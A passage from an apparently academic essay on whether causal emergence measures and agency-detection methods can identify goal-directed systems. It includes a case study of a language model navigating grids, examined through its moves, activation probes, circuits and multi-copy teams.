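They also criticise Kenton and colleagues' test because it requires the modeller to label some variables as *mechanisms*, meaning the rules that connect other variables. The same causal model can appear with or without such labels, and the test finds an agent only in the labelled version.

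MEG can't favour a coarse level in the way that CP does. Any goal about a coarse outcome, such as "a warm room", is also a goal about the detailed outcomes that count as warm. A search through every goal about detailed outcomes therefore includes every coarse goal, so the best score for coarse outcomes can never be higher than the best score for detailed ones.

MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment where an agent in a grid had to reach any square in a target region. They widened the region from one square to four. As the region grew, the score for the agent's true goal fell, because succeeding by luck became easier. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained its behaviour better.

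If the analyst allows a wide enough range of goals, any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. MEG can also give the railway points a perfect score if the analyst treats the lever as an instruction and following it as the goal.

### What the modeller has to choose first

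Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. The observer must decide how to apply each condition. For example, when a person uses a stick, the observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions is adaptive depends on whether any change of action counts or only a change of rule. Abel and colleagues call a full set of these decisions a *reference frame* and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame.

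Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the mathematics for later work. It doesn't imply that every frame is equally good. They mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible basis for choosing a frame, but leave the question open. Causal emergence might seem to offer another basis, so we should check which of the modeller's choices it could settle.

| Choice | Who needs it | Could EI or CP make it? |
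|---|---|---|
| Where the agent ends and its surroundings begin | Abel and colleagues | No, they score whatever system the modeller supplies |
| Which variables to use, and how finely to divide them | All three | In part, as with the thermostat's dial |
| Which variables are mechanisms | Kenton and colleagues | No, a matrix has no such labels |
| Which variables are decisions and which are possible goals | MacDermott and colleagues | No, they ignore what the states stand for |
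| What makes a goal meaningful | Abel and colleagues | No, a lever scores the same as a dial |
| What counts as adapting | Abel and colleagues | No, the two mice score the same |

Hoel seems to accept the first limitation. When a reader asked about another measure, Hoel said it sounded useful for finding the boundaries of systems and named integrated information theory, not EI, as an alternative.

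CP could still be useful for choosing variables. Kenton and colleagues say that the level of coarse-graining can affect whether their method discovers an agent, and they offer only general advice on choosing it. A researcher could use CP to find candidate coarse variables, discard any that give inconsistent predictions, and then test the rest for adaptation. For example, if CP produced both the dial and the blinking light as candidates, the researcher could use the agency test to decide between them.

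### One AI system at four levels

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of open squares and walls. The model receives the whole grid as text, reasons in words and chooses one move at a time until it reaches a goal square or runs out of moves. We can describe the model by its circuits, activations or text, and we could also make several copies work as a team.

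EI can't rank all four of these descriptions, even in principle, because such measures compare complete descriptions of the same system. A team contains other models, so it isn't a coarser description of one model. The text leaves out the internal calculation, and a circuit leaves out most of the network. The measures are also hard to compute for large networks.

#### Text and moves

The model's moves fit the goal of reaching the square fairly well. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it wasn't just following a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the square in all 100 trials.

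The model also collected the key in 17 per cent of trials with no door, where the key was useless. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves in those trials were towards the key. When two paths to the goal were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. The model may have a weak tendency to pursue keys for their own sake, or it may have learned that puzzles with keys usually require them, but we can't tell which from its moves alone.

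Findings like these justify predicting that the model will usually head for the goal square and that a key may distract it. They don't show that it represents the goal internally, or that it would pursue the same goal elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues caution that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with a different goal may behave well when that serves its purposes.

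#### Activations

*Activations* are the numbers that a network calculates while it runs. Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small models that predict particular facts from those numbers. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and also recovered plans several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in words, its activations contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

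This is evidence that the network has information about the goal square, which someone who thinks of goals as internal states would want. It doesn't show that the network uses that information to choose its moves, since a probe can detect information that has no effect on behaviour. A stronger test would change the goal's position in the activations, like turning the thermostat's dial, while leaving the grid alone, and check whether the model moves to the new position. Such experiments are possible, since earlier researchers found that a model trained on the board game Othello had a representation of the board that affected its behaviour.

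An overall emergence score for the same activations would be much weaker evidence of what the network is pursuing. Pigozzi and Levin describe their score for 64 neurons as a measure of "selfhood" or integration. Even if they are right, an integrated network could be pursuing the goal square, the key or nothing.

#### Circuits

In this field, a *circuit* is a small set of a network's components that produces some behaviour. A researcher might find one that compares the agent's position with that of the goal square and makes moves towards it more likely. If changing the circuit changed the moves as expected, the researcher could claim to know part of how the model pursues the square, and might be able to predict when it will fail.

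The claim would also depend on the components the researcher left out. Méloux and colleagues warn that research on AI networks often produces false positives and explanations that don't generalise. A popular test copies internal values from one run of a network into another and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The test checks only the output, so a circuit can pass it perfectly even if the explanation gets the intermediate steps wrong.

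The lack of a single "goal circuit" also doesn't show that the system has no goal. Méloux and colleagues describe a study in which neuroscientists applied the standard methods of their field to a simple microprocessor. They could observe every part of it but failed to recover meaningful high-level properties. The processor did have organised functions, so failing to find a function isn't strong evidence that it doesn't exist.

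#### A team

Suppose one copy of the model suggests moves and another copy scores the suggestions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar system, in which an *actor* chooses whatever action a *critic* rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward for each action. Their detailed model has two agents, one that seeks high ratings and one that seeks accurate predictions, and neither has reward as its objective. A coarser model treats the pair as one agent that seeks reward, which matches how the system behaves.

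They also show how a careless description can hide this. If the modeller treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a passive part, the analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Studying each program separately could lead to the same mistake, so a developer has good reason to test the programs together even if each seems harmless on its own.

Attributing a goal to a team doesn't justify attributing the same goal to each member. The number of agents identified can also depend on the method. When a person and a robot share the same objective, Kenton and colleagues' procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The same error could occur with several copies of a language model given the same instructions, even if each copy would keep pursuing the goal after the others stopped.
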